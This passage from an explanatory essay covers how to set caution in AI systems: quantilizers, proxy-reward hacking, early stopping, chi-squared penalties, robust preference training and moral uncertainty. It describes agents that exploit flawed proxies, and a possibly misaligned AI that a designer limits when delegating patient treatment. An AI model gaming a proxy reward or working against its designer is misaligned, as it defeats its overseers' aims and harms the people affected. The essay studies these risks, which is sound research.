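Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed proxies. In one, a car should reach a finish line but earns reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot should move forward but earns reward for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than full optimisation in all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, at q = 0.01,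 but somewhat worse in the other two. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks that approximated the top fraction from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, so these results are better evidence about the practical difficulties than about the theorem.

If a system quantilizes each decision in a series separately and the harms simply add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the base policy's. But some harms come from combinations of actions, such as a series of ordinary trades that together crash a market. With q = 0.5, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become about a million times as likely as under the base policy. To keep that factor below 100, q would have to be at least 0.79, so the system could discard only the worst fifth of its options each time. It could instead quantilize whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q, but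 it would then have to compare a huge number of plans.

### Two inputs that nobody supplies

The calculation of q = 0.01 assumed that the developer knew the base policy's expected cost and how much cost was tolerable. In practice, a developer knows neither. MIRI notes that the results depend strongly on how the developer specifies the base distribution. For example, "what a person would do" could refer to an expert or a novice, acting carefully or in a hurry, and the chance of disaster differs in each case.

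The base policy's expected harm is also hard to measure when disasters are rare. If 10,000 recorded decisions include no disaster, a 95 per cent upper bound on the disaster rate is about 0.0003. To keep the agent's disaster rate below a tolerable 0.01, q would then have to be at least 0.03. Showing that the base rate is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 decisions without a disaster. The system that imitates those decisions may also make mistakes that people never would, and quantilizing could also multiply the expected harm from those mistakes by 1/q.

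How much harm to tolerate is a judgement about what the benefits would justify, so more records can't settle it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, which also limits what the system can achieve. If people would find a solution to a hard problem one time in a billion, the quantilizer would find it at most once in ten million attempts. The same cap limits how often it hands the task to an unrestricted optimiser. Critics of systems that aim only for "good enough" results worry about this, because building a maximiser is an effective way to get such results. If the base policy would hand over the task once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

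### Why an angle gives a stopping point

Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping optimisation early that requires knowing only the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward function, not the base policy's expected cost.

We can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. Its total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation. A change in policy is then a vector, and for a change of a given size, the gain in reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that vector and the vector of rewards.

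Suppose the next change makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward function is at most θ away from the proxy. The angle between the change and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. Once this exceeds 90 degrees, the change might reduce the true reward. That is the same as saying

cos φ < sin θ

With θ = 30 degrees, a change at 50 degrees to the proxy is safe because it is at most 80 degrees from the true reward, but a change at 70 degrees isn't, because it could be 100 degrees away.

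An optimiser that always takes the steepest available path uses up the best directions first, so cos φ keeps falling as training continues. Because cos φ stays below the threshold after crossing it, stopping when it first crosses gives the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along the path. If an optimiser doesn't follow this pattern, the rule may stop it too soon, but still prevents the true reward from falling.

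Karwowski and colleagues were somewhat surprised by how much reward early stopping lost in their simulations. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, and how they optimised the proxy made little difference. They recommend the method mainly when it is essential that true reward not fall. They also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward, which would reduce the loss from setting θ too high.

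A developer who isn't tied to one training path can do better. Karwowski and colleagues show that, among all policies, the one with the best worst case maximises the proxy minus a penalty on the part of its behaviour perpendicular to the proxy. The penalty's weight is proportional to tan θ, which is 0.18 at 10 degrees, 0.58 at 30 degrees and 1.73 at 60 degrees. In both versions, the designer has to choose θ.

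### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan start from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. A strong correlation doesn't prevent this, because it describes only the base policy's usual behaviour.

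A short derivation gives their guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error e, where e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A new policy changes the probability of each outcome by a factor m, so the average of e under the new policy equals the average of (m − 1)e under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ², where χ² is the base policy's average of (m − 1)². Therefore

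true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²] / r

The quantity χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. Laidlaw and his co-authors use it as the penalty for departing from the base policy, with a weight that depends on r. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle whose sine is √(1 − r²). The guarantee therefore has the same form as the stopping rule, with a different measure of distance. The new policy is sure to beat the base policy if its proxy gain per unit of √χ² exceeds that sine.

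For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy, we can calculate how strong the correlation must be to guarantee that the quantilizer does no worse than the base policy.

| q | Average proxy gain (standard deviations) | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |

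Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than relative entropy to large increases in the probability of rare events. If a system raises the probability of a disaster from one in 10,000 decisions to one in 100, the relative entropy is 0.036 but χ² is 0.98. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has nearly the same χ² but a relative entropy of 0.69. Laidlaw and his co-authors report that penalising χ² prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty did in several realistic settings, including language-model training.

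The designer has to supply r, and rare disasters make it hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it ignores a disaster that costs 10 standard deviations and happens once in 10,000 decisions. The true correlation is about 0.995. But a sample of 1,000 decisions has a 90 per cent chance of including no disaster, in which case the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the designer would conclude that no penalty was necessary.

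### The worst among the most credible hypotheses

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that applies maximin to its own beliefs. The agent assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates them as it learns. It then selects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and plans for the worst of these.

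Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the risky option is worth 1.5, 1.2 and −5 under them. At a level of 0.95, the agent keeps the first two hypotheses. The risky option is worth at least 1.2 under both, so the agent prefers it to a safe payoff of 1. At a level of 0.99, the agent keeps all three and takes the safe payoff, because the risky option could be worth −5. A Bayesian would value the risky option at about 1.35 and take it.

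An agent this pessimistic might never explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor act and learns from the result. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it lets the mentor act falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to ever cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous events in advance.

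The proofs assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real machine has. The designer also has to choose the level, and more evidence may not make that choice matter less. If the first and third hypotheses differ only about an action that nobody has tried, data about other things can't change the ratio between their probabilities. Once the data have ruled out the second hypothesis, the third has a probability of about 0.022. A level of 0.97 leaves it out and a level of 0.98 keeps it in, so whether the agent takes the risky option depends on which of the two levels the designer chose.

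### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

A designer may also be unsure what objective an AI system is pursuing. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a designer who can let an AI choose which patients receive a treatment. The AI may be aligned with the designer or working directly against them. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps them and −1 if it harms them, and not treating them is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment would help. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone in the groups where this share is above half and nobody in the others.

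The designer has two ways to limit the AI. One is to fix how many patients it treats in each group. The other is to restrict how much its information reveals about which patients would benefit. The worst case is that the AI is misaligned and has information that lets it do as much harm as the limits allow. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as they allow. If w is the weight on the worst case, the designer chooses the limits that maximise

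w × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − w) × (best-case payoff)

Suppose treatment would help 4/9 of the patients in a group, and w is 5/8. An AI with unrestricted information that treats 4/9 of the group could pick exactly the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, or only patients who wouldn't, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted payoff is (5/8)(−4/9) + (3/8)(4/9) = −1/9, so the designer would rather treat nobody.

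Suppose the designer instead gives the AI information that never puts a patient's chance of benefit below 1/3, and lets it treat a sixth of the group. An aligned AI can still pick patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. Every patient a misaligned AI can treat has at least a 1/3 chance of benefit, so the worst payoff is only −1/18. The weighted payoff is now 1/36, and Fudenberg and Liang prove that no other limits give a higher payoff at this weight.

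The best limits are asymmetric. In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer should allow information that identifies clear successes, but may restrict information that identifies clear failures, because a misaligned AI would use it to choose whom to harm. In a group where treatment usually works, the reverse is true. With unrestricted information, each unit gained in the best case means a unit lost in the worst case, so any designer whose weight on the worst case, w, is above a half would exclude the AI. Limiting only the number of treatments doesn't improve this trade-off.

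Fudenberg and Liang vary w to trace a frontier of best-case and worst-case payoffs, which has a similar purpose to the frontiers for choosing a radius. Their formulas give the following cut-offs for their example with three age groups.

| Age group | Share helped by treatment | Unrestricted information if w is below | No delegation if w is at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.28 | 0.90 |
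| 40–75 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

A very cautious designer relies on the AI only for the youngest group, where the usual decision is close to a coin toss. As they accept more downside, they add the middle group and then the oldest, and relax the limits on information. The order depends on how well the limits work in each group. In the youngest group, the designer can ensure that even a badly chosen patient has nearly a 44 per cent chance of benefit. In the oldest, they can't guarantee more than 10 per cent.

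The designer still has to choose w, which depends on both the probability that the AI is misaligned and how useful the information turns out to be in each case. A designer who thinks misalignment has a 5 per cent chance therefore can't simply set w to 0.05. The model also assumes that the designer knows how much the information could reveal. A capable AI might infer a patient's prospects from details that seemed harmless, and the worst case would then be worse than the designer had calculated. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems, and designers who learn from experience, to future work.

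### Caution in written instructions

AI developers also ask for caution in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its written guidance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to prefer cautious actions when other things are equal, and to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for lower variance, especially in new or unclear situations. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to limit side effects, particularly those that are hard to reverse, but neither document specifies how much caution to apply.

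The degree of caution makes a large difference. When the decision maker could buy any quantity of the risky option, a robustness penalty of θ = 2 reduced the mean payoff nine times as much as θ = 10 did. Both settings accept a worse expected outcome for lower variance, so a model instructed only to make that trade could use either one, and the wording alone would not show whether it had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

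No single θ suits both editing an essay and deleting a company's records, whereas a model that can assess the stakes can adjust its caution to each task. Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it counts unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones. The emphasis on irreversible effects better targets the outcomes people most want to avoid. Developers could make such instructions easier to test by adding worked cases that show, for example, how much delay is acceptable to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing a file.

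### When the base policy is harmful

Staying close to the base policy can mean giving up a large gain, even when that policy is safe. In the first example, the base policy's hidden cost was 0.0001, so the expected hidden cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 0.01. Suppose that this quantilizer would raise the average proxy score by 0.5, measured in the same units. If the hidden cost includes everything that the proxy overstates, the true gain is at least 0.49. To justify pure imitation instead, a developer would have to argue that the estimate of 0.0001 is far too low, or that the proxy also misses some large benefits of ordinary behaviour.

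The guarantees are also less useful when the base policy itself does harm. If its expected harm is 0.02 and the tolerable level is 0.01, no value of q is safe enough, because even q = 1, which just follows the base policy, has an expected harm of 0.02. Similarly, a guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as a mentor offers little reassurance if the mentor is careless.

A tight limit can make a system continue a harmful practice even when its proxy correctly ranks the alternatives higher. Suppose doctors at a clinic give an outdated and harmful drug to 60 per cent of patients with some condition, and the proxy correctly ranks every other treatment above it. With q = 0.8, which looks cautious because it stays close to what the doctors already do, the quantilizer still gives the drug half the time, because the better treatments make up only 40 per cent of the base policy. With q =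 0.5, it gives the drug 20 per cent of the time, and it stops entirely only when q is 0.4 or lower.

The clinic could avoid this by removing the drug from the base policy before the system starts to optimise. That works for harms people already recognise and agree about. But if most doctors wrongly believed a practice was safe, the base policy would look trustworthy in the records, and a large q would preserve the mistake.

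## Setting caution when people or moral theories disagree

Nobody at the clinic wants to harm patients, so better evidence about the drug would settle what to do. Other disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the facts. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Some people think it should answer in full, because they value access to information or believe adults should decide for themselves. Others care more about the few users who might want to hurt themselves.

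More data may not reduce this kind of disagreement. A large survey could reveal exactly what each group values and how many people belong to it, but it would confirm that every group holds its values, so a detection-error test wouldn't remove any group's values from the uncertainty set. Data can still help when the disagreement is partly factual, for example if people would change their minds after learning how often detailed answers lead to harm. For the disagreement that remains, the size of the set determines how much protection to give the people a decision suits least, so choosing that size is a normative judgment.

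### Three value systems and one parameter

Suppose the developer is considering three policies. The assistant could answer in detail (A), give general information and suggest seeing a doctor (B), or only refer the user to a doctor (C). The table shows how good each policy is according to people who care most about information, autonomy or safety.

| Policy | Information | Autonomy | Safety | Average | Minimum |
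|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A has the highest average and C the highest minimum. A developer who cares about both can put a weight of 1 − ε on the average and ε on the minimum:

score = (1 − ε) × average + ε × minimum

A then scores 5 − 10ε, B scores 4 − 2ε and C scores 3. The developer chooses A when ε is below 0.125, B when ε is between 0.125 and 0.5, and C when ε is above 0.5.

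This rule is the same as maximin over a set of weightings. A hypothetical adversary divides a total weight of 1 among the three value systems but must give each at least (1 − ε)/3. These minimum weights add up to 1 − ε, and the adversary puts the remaining ε on whichever system gives the policy its lowest score, which leads to the formula above. The set contains only equal weights when ε is 0 and every possible weighting when ε is 1.

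Researchers also limit the adversary by *total variation distance*, the amount of weight it can move between value systems, or by relative entropy. The choice changes at the same weight on safety in each case, but that weight corresponds to a different parameter value.

| Measure of the set's size | Switch from A to B | Switch from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight on safety | 0.42 | 0.67 |
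| ε | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance from equal weights | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Relative entropy from equal weights | 0.015 | 0.231 |

B is a reasonable compromise even though it isn't the best policy under any of the three value systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe a drug that partly cures a patient's skin complaint, or one of two other drugs. One of those two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the partial cure, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

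### Comparing the scales

The calculation assumes that one point is worth the same in every column. Suppose the developer decides that each point on the safety scale is worth two points on the others. The safety scores become −10, 4 and 6. A then scores 3.33 − 13.33ε, B scores 4.67 − 0.67ε and C scores 4 − ε. B wins at every value of ε, even though nobody has changed their ranking of the policies and the evidence about what people value is the same.

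The choice of policy also depends on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 8 to all the original safety scores raises every policy's average equally, so A still ranks first when ε is 0. But the lowest scores become 3 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the developer would now switch from A to B at an ε of 0.33 and would never choose C. Comparing policies by their lowest scores therefore requires the scales to have comparable levels as well as the comparable units needed for averages.

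Reward models don't provide either of these, because comparisons leave the zero point arbitrary and can't separate how much people care from how attentively they choose. If safety-minded annotators were twice as attentive as the others, a standard reward model fitted to their choices would double the gaps between their scores, and the developer might choose B just because those annotators read the answers more carefully.

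### Training for the people served worst

Machine-learning researchers have built worst-case rules for groups into training. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained models to reduce their loss on whichever group of examples they handled worst. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the idea to people's preferences with MaxMin-RLHF. They fitted a separate reward model to each group of annotators, then trained a language model to raise the lowest group's reward. They reported win rates more than 16 per cent higher than ordinary RLHF on average, and over 33 per cent higher for minority groups. The same year, Ramesh and colleagues developed a version that doesn't need reward models and gives more weight to groups with high losses as training goes on.

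If the adversary can choose any weighting of the groups, as when ε is 1, the developer has no radius to set but still has to decide what counts as a group. If they divide the safety group into people worried about self-harm and people worried about poisoning others, whichever half has the lower score can determine the outcome. Dividing groups more finely therefore makes the rule more cautious.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, instead keep the group weights within a set total variation distance of the groups' shares of the training data. Their adversary can also slightly alter the model's internal representation of each prompt and reverse some of the preference labels. A separate radius limits each of the three changes.

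The effect of reversing labels is easy to calculate. Let m be the log odds that the language model implicitly assigns to people preferring the answer they chose. The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as m increases, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If the adversary can reverse a fraction ρ of the labels, the loss gains an extra term of ρm when m is positive. The total is then lowest at

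m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

which corresponds to a probability of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the model aims for 80 per cent confidence in each recorded preference, and with ρ at 0.5 or above it learns no preference at all.

Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts expressing emotions. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the examples into six groups. Each group made up between 3 and 40 per cent of the training data, but all six had equal shares of the test data. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons the models got right.

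| Training method | Smaller model, average | Smaller model, worst group | Larger model, average | Larger model, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 81.8 | 76.2 | 88.2 | 83.4 |
| Group weights only | 83.0 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 83.4 |
| All three kinds | 84.6 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 83.5 |

Changing the group weights barely helped the worst group. For the smaller model, changing the prompts alone raised its accuracy to 80.4 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't come from protecting groups. The groups were clusters of similar text, not people with different values.

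In a second test, which was closer to a change in values, the reward used to pick the better answer shifted from favouring mostly fear to mostly anger. Worst-group accuracy for the smaller model was 82.3 per cent with all three kinds of robustness and 78.2 per cent without any. For the larger model, it was 81.3 per cent with all three and 81.4 per cent without any.

Jian and Yang tried a few values for each radius and kept those with the highest average accuracy on validation data. The validation data had the same mix of groups as the training data, so a radius that improved accuracy for a small group but slightly reduced it for a large one would have scored lower. They found that the group radius had a fairly mild effect and that too large a label radius reduced accuracy. They leave a principled way of choosing the radii to future work.

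Developers can avoid some disagreements by letting users state their own priorities. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Because a model trained on many weightings may follow some of them badly, an adversary shifts training towards the weightings with the lowest scores.

The adversary picks a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine which weightings are common and how tightly they cluster. Lee and colleagues keep each parameter between 0.001 and 100, which lets the adversary concentrate nearly all the practice on a narrow range of weightings. They set these limits to keep the adversary's calculations well behaved, not to decide how much protection the worst-served users should get.

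The table compares this method with Bone Soups, which merges several separately trained models and was the best of the other methods on most of these measures. The scores are rewards weighted by the stated priorities.

| Objectives | Method | Average over weightings | Worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | Adversarial | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Harmless and helpful | Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 |
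| Humorous and helpful | Adversarial | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Humorous and helpful | Bone Soups | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Good and faithful summaries | Adversarial | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Good and faithful summaries | Bone Soups | 0.65 | −0.18 |

For the assistant tasks, training on the worst weightings raised both the average and the minimum, so the developer faced no tradeoff between them. On summaries, where the two objectives barely conflict, it had no advantage on either measure. The method considers only weightings of the listed objectives, so it doesn't protect someone who cares mainly about privacy if privacy isn't on the list.

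Lee and colleagues also had to handle objectives with different scales, since one with numerically larger rewards would dominate the adversary's choices. They replace each reward with something close to its rank among the answers in the batch, but only for the adversary. The language model still trains on the raw rewards, so the choice of units affects what it learns.

Some disagreements can't be represented by giving each policy a score. Suppose three equal groups rank the policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and no set of scores can match all three majorities. Nash methods instead use a mixture of policies that does well against any rival. Here, picking each policy a third of the time wins half of all comparisons on average, whichever policy the rival picks.

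In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the rival answer and change how many people prefer one answer to another. The adversary can choose any table of preference probabilities whose relative entropy from the estimated table, summed over all pairs of answers, is at most ρ. This makes the system less likely to rely on narrow majorities, because turning a 52 per cent majority into an even split adds only 0.0008 to this sum.

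Ahmed and colleagues write that domain experts or users generally choose the radius ρ, and they suggest a statistical bound when the doubt comes from limited data. In their experiments on 60 small artificial games, policies trained with ρ = 0.2 achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement in worst-case performance when evaluated at the same radius. When evaluated at a radius of only 0.05, they did worse on average than policies trained without robustness, and policies trained with ρ = 0.4 didn't beat the non-robust ones in any game.

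They also simulated three groups of annotators who preferred detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews. They evaluated the robust policy under random weightings of the groups within a relative entropy of 0.05 from equal weights, which allows up to about 49 per cent on one group. The policy was preferable under 98.6 per cent of these weightings when ρ was 0.01 in training and under 93.4 per cent when it was 0.15, so more caution didn't help. However, a policy could be preferable under most weightings and still make one group worse off.

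In a third experiment, three AI judges not used in training compared summaries from robust and ordinary policies. They preferred the robust policy's summaries in 49 to 73 per cent of comparisons. One judge favoured the robust policy trained with the smaller radius, and the other two favoured the one trained with the larger radius.

### Moral theories with different stakes

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem. The best-known proposal, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for it under that theory. The decision maker multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability that the theory is true and adds up the results. With three equally likely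 theories, this is the earlier rule with ε set to 0.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes someone who could lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment and who gives Kantian ethics a probability of one third and utilitarianism two thirds. Telling the truth is worth 10 under Kantian ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, while lying is worth −100 under Kantian ethics and 2 under utilitarianism. The expected values are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so this person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is probably right. With these values, they should tell the truth whenever they give Kantian ethics a probability above one in 111.

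Many people find this sensible, but the same reasoning leads to *fanaticism*, where a very improbable theory determines what to do because so much is at stake under it. If the Kantian numbers were a thousand times larger, a probability of about one in 110,000 would be enough for the Kantian theory to determine the choice. Baker argues that these amplified theories are difficult to dismiss because they recommend the same actions as the originals and explain them in the same way, so no example could count against an amplified theory without also counting against the original. Two reward functions that fit the same comparisons are just as hard to tell apart.

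MacAskill and his co-authors reply that fanaticism also arises in ordinary decisions, where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it under moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. One common solution is to cap how much anything can matter, but someone who is unsure about ethics can't rule out theories without a cap, such as the view that each additional happy life is as valuable as the last.

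*Normalisation* puts the theories on a common scale by giving each one's scores the same variance. Equally probable theories then have roughly equal influence, and doubling a theory's units has no effect. In the medicine example, A has the highest normalised average. However, the size of the stakes no longer counts. If A's safety score were −500 instead of −5, its normalised score would only move from 1.40 to 1.41 standard deviations below the safety average, and A would still rank first.

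Baker considers this loss unacceptable. He imagines someone who assigns equal probability to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence over how this person spends their money, though far more is at stake if Singer is right.

People can also manipulate the method when the variance depends on which options are available. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy that scores 0 for information and autonomy and −500 for safety. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the variance of the safety scores so much that the normalized difference between A and C almost disappears. The safety group would lose nearly all its influence over the three serious options.

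Baker points to other approaches that aren't fanatical. Under "My Favourite Theory", people act on the theory they consider most likely. In a "moral parliament", each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates debate and bargain. Some philosophers reject hedging and hold that people should do what the true theory requires.

These approaches also have problems. If the probabilities were 34 per cent for safety and 33 per cent each for information and autonomy, My Favourite Theory would choose C, although A is best under the other two theories, which have a combined probability of 66 per cent. A moral parliament could reach a compromise such as B, but the result would depend on the bargaining rules. Fanaticism is a serious objection to averaging without limits, but it doesn't follow that a good rule should ignore the stakes.

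### When a small group decides

Maximin doesn't use probabilities or population shares, so even a very small group can determine the outcome. If only 1 per cent of people hold the safety values and the rest are split between information and autonomy, pure maximin still selects C. If the average is weighted by group size, the developer chooses A when ε is below 0.41, B when it is between 0.41 and 0.66, and C when it is higher.

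A small group that wanted B could also get it under averaging, by exaggerating how bad A is. If the same 1 per cent gave A a score of −500, A's average would fall to 4.90, just below B's 4.97. Limiting scores to a fixed range would prevent this, but it would also understate a harm that really was that severe.

Sometimes a small group should decide the outcome. If one pupil in a hundred has a severe peanut allergy, a school is right to stop serving peanuts, even though most pupils would slightly prefer to have them. Maximin is appealing here because the minority would lose much more than everyone else. But it would give the same power to a group that would be only slightly worse off, or that wanted to stop others from doing something harmless. Developers therefore have to decide which complaints count before they apply maximin.

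They can also cap each group's weight at a multiple of its share of the population. With a cap of five times, the safety group's weight could rise from 1 to 5 per cent and A would still win easily. The developer would switch to B only if the cap were above about 42 times. This approach protects minorities without letting a tiny one decide the outcome, but the multiple is another parameter to choose.

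The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for using the average. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed expected utility theory, impartiality between people, and a principle that society should choose an option that is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. From these assumptions he derived a form of utilitarianism for a fixed population.

Applying maximin to final outcomes can violate that last principle. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two groups gets 10 and which gets 0, while an alternative policy gives both groups 4. The coin toss gives everyone an expected payoff of 5, so everyone prefers it if the payoffs are utilities. Under maximin, the alternative is better because the coin toss always leaves one group with 0. Defenders of maximin can reply that a fair chance is little comfort to the group that loses, which is more convincing when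 the loss is permanent than when the coin will soon be tossed again.

### Whose attitude to risk

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk for an artificial agent depends on whom it acts for. She calls this the *moral proxy problem*. If the agent stands in for an individual user, it should respect that user's attitude to risk, and a reasonable person may be quite cautious about a choice they face once. If it stands in for its designers, they are responsible for all its decisions and should consider the combined results. Over many independent decisions, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the designers should be close to neutral about risk.

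In the earlier choice between the safe and risky options, a single user who takes the risky option has a 31 per cent chance of getting less than the safe payoff of 1. If 100 users take it and their results are independent, the chance that they average less than 1 is about three in ten million. A cautious user could therefore reasonably want the safe option while the designer, looking at the same numbers, wanted the agent to take the risk every time.

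Neither answer works in every case. If all the users are cautious, a designer who makes the agent take the risk for a better total overrides every one of them. But if the agent follows each user's wishes, it may impose risks on people who never agreed to them. For example, a self-driving car's passengers might accept more danger to pedestrians than the pedestrians would.

Designers also can't rely on good and bad luck cancelling out across users when the same mistake affects everyone. If the true mean of the risky option is 0.5, all 100 users face that lower mean, and adding more users doesn't help. Errors in a widely used reward model are often shared in this way. A designer could therefore be neutral about the luck of individual users and still be very cautious about errors in the objective.

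Thoma's distinction also affects how to handle disagreement. An agent that acts for individuals can adopt each user's values, as Lee and colleagues' model does when it follows stated priorities, so the developer doesn't need one compromise for everybody. This works for humour or answer length, but less well for the medicine question, because the safety group is concerned about what other users will do with the answer.

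### Who chooses the parameter

Ahmed and colleagues mention domain experts and users as the people who would choose the radius. Experts can do this well when the uncertainty comes from a small sample, because they can calculate how far the estimated preferences might be from the true ones. They have no similar expertise in how much a minority's objection should count. Users have a better claim to decide that, but they disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the policies.

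Voting on ε doesn't avoid this difficulty. In the example with three equal groups, people who value information or autonomy know that A wins when ε is below 0.125. They make up two thirds of the voters, so they could vote for a low ε and get A. The minority would have no more protection than in a direct vote on the policies. A vote on ε is more useful if people vote before they know which decisions ε will affect.

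In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to identify the true morality. He considers the *veil of ignorance*, where people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. The veil makes it harder for people to favour themselves, but it doesn't determine ε. John Rawls argued that people behind it would give priority to the worst-off, while John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average utility.

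Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a game in which an AI assistant could help a group of players gather resources. Players who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off. This suggests that many people want ε to be above zero when they can't tell who will benefit. The result doesn't give a value for ε, and people might choose differently when the stakes are higher than in a game.

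Developers have also asked the public directly about values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The voting software identified groups of people with similar opinions, and the organisers favoured rules with support across the groups. This kind of procedure already gives minorities some protection, and its organisers must decide how much support to require from each group.

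People may not have to agree on an exact ε. Every ε between 0.125 and 0.5 leads to B, so someone who wants 0.2 and someone who wants 0.4 can accept the same policy. A developer could publish the range of ε that leads to each policy, with each group's scores and the assumptions used to compare them. Doubling the safety scale extends B's range to every value of ε, so people who disagree about how to compare the scores might still settle on B. But if the developer halved the scale, A would win up to an ε of 0.38, and the person who wanted 0.2 would no longer accept B.
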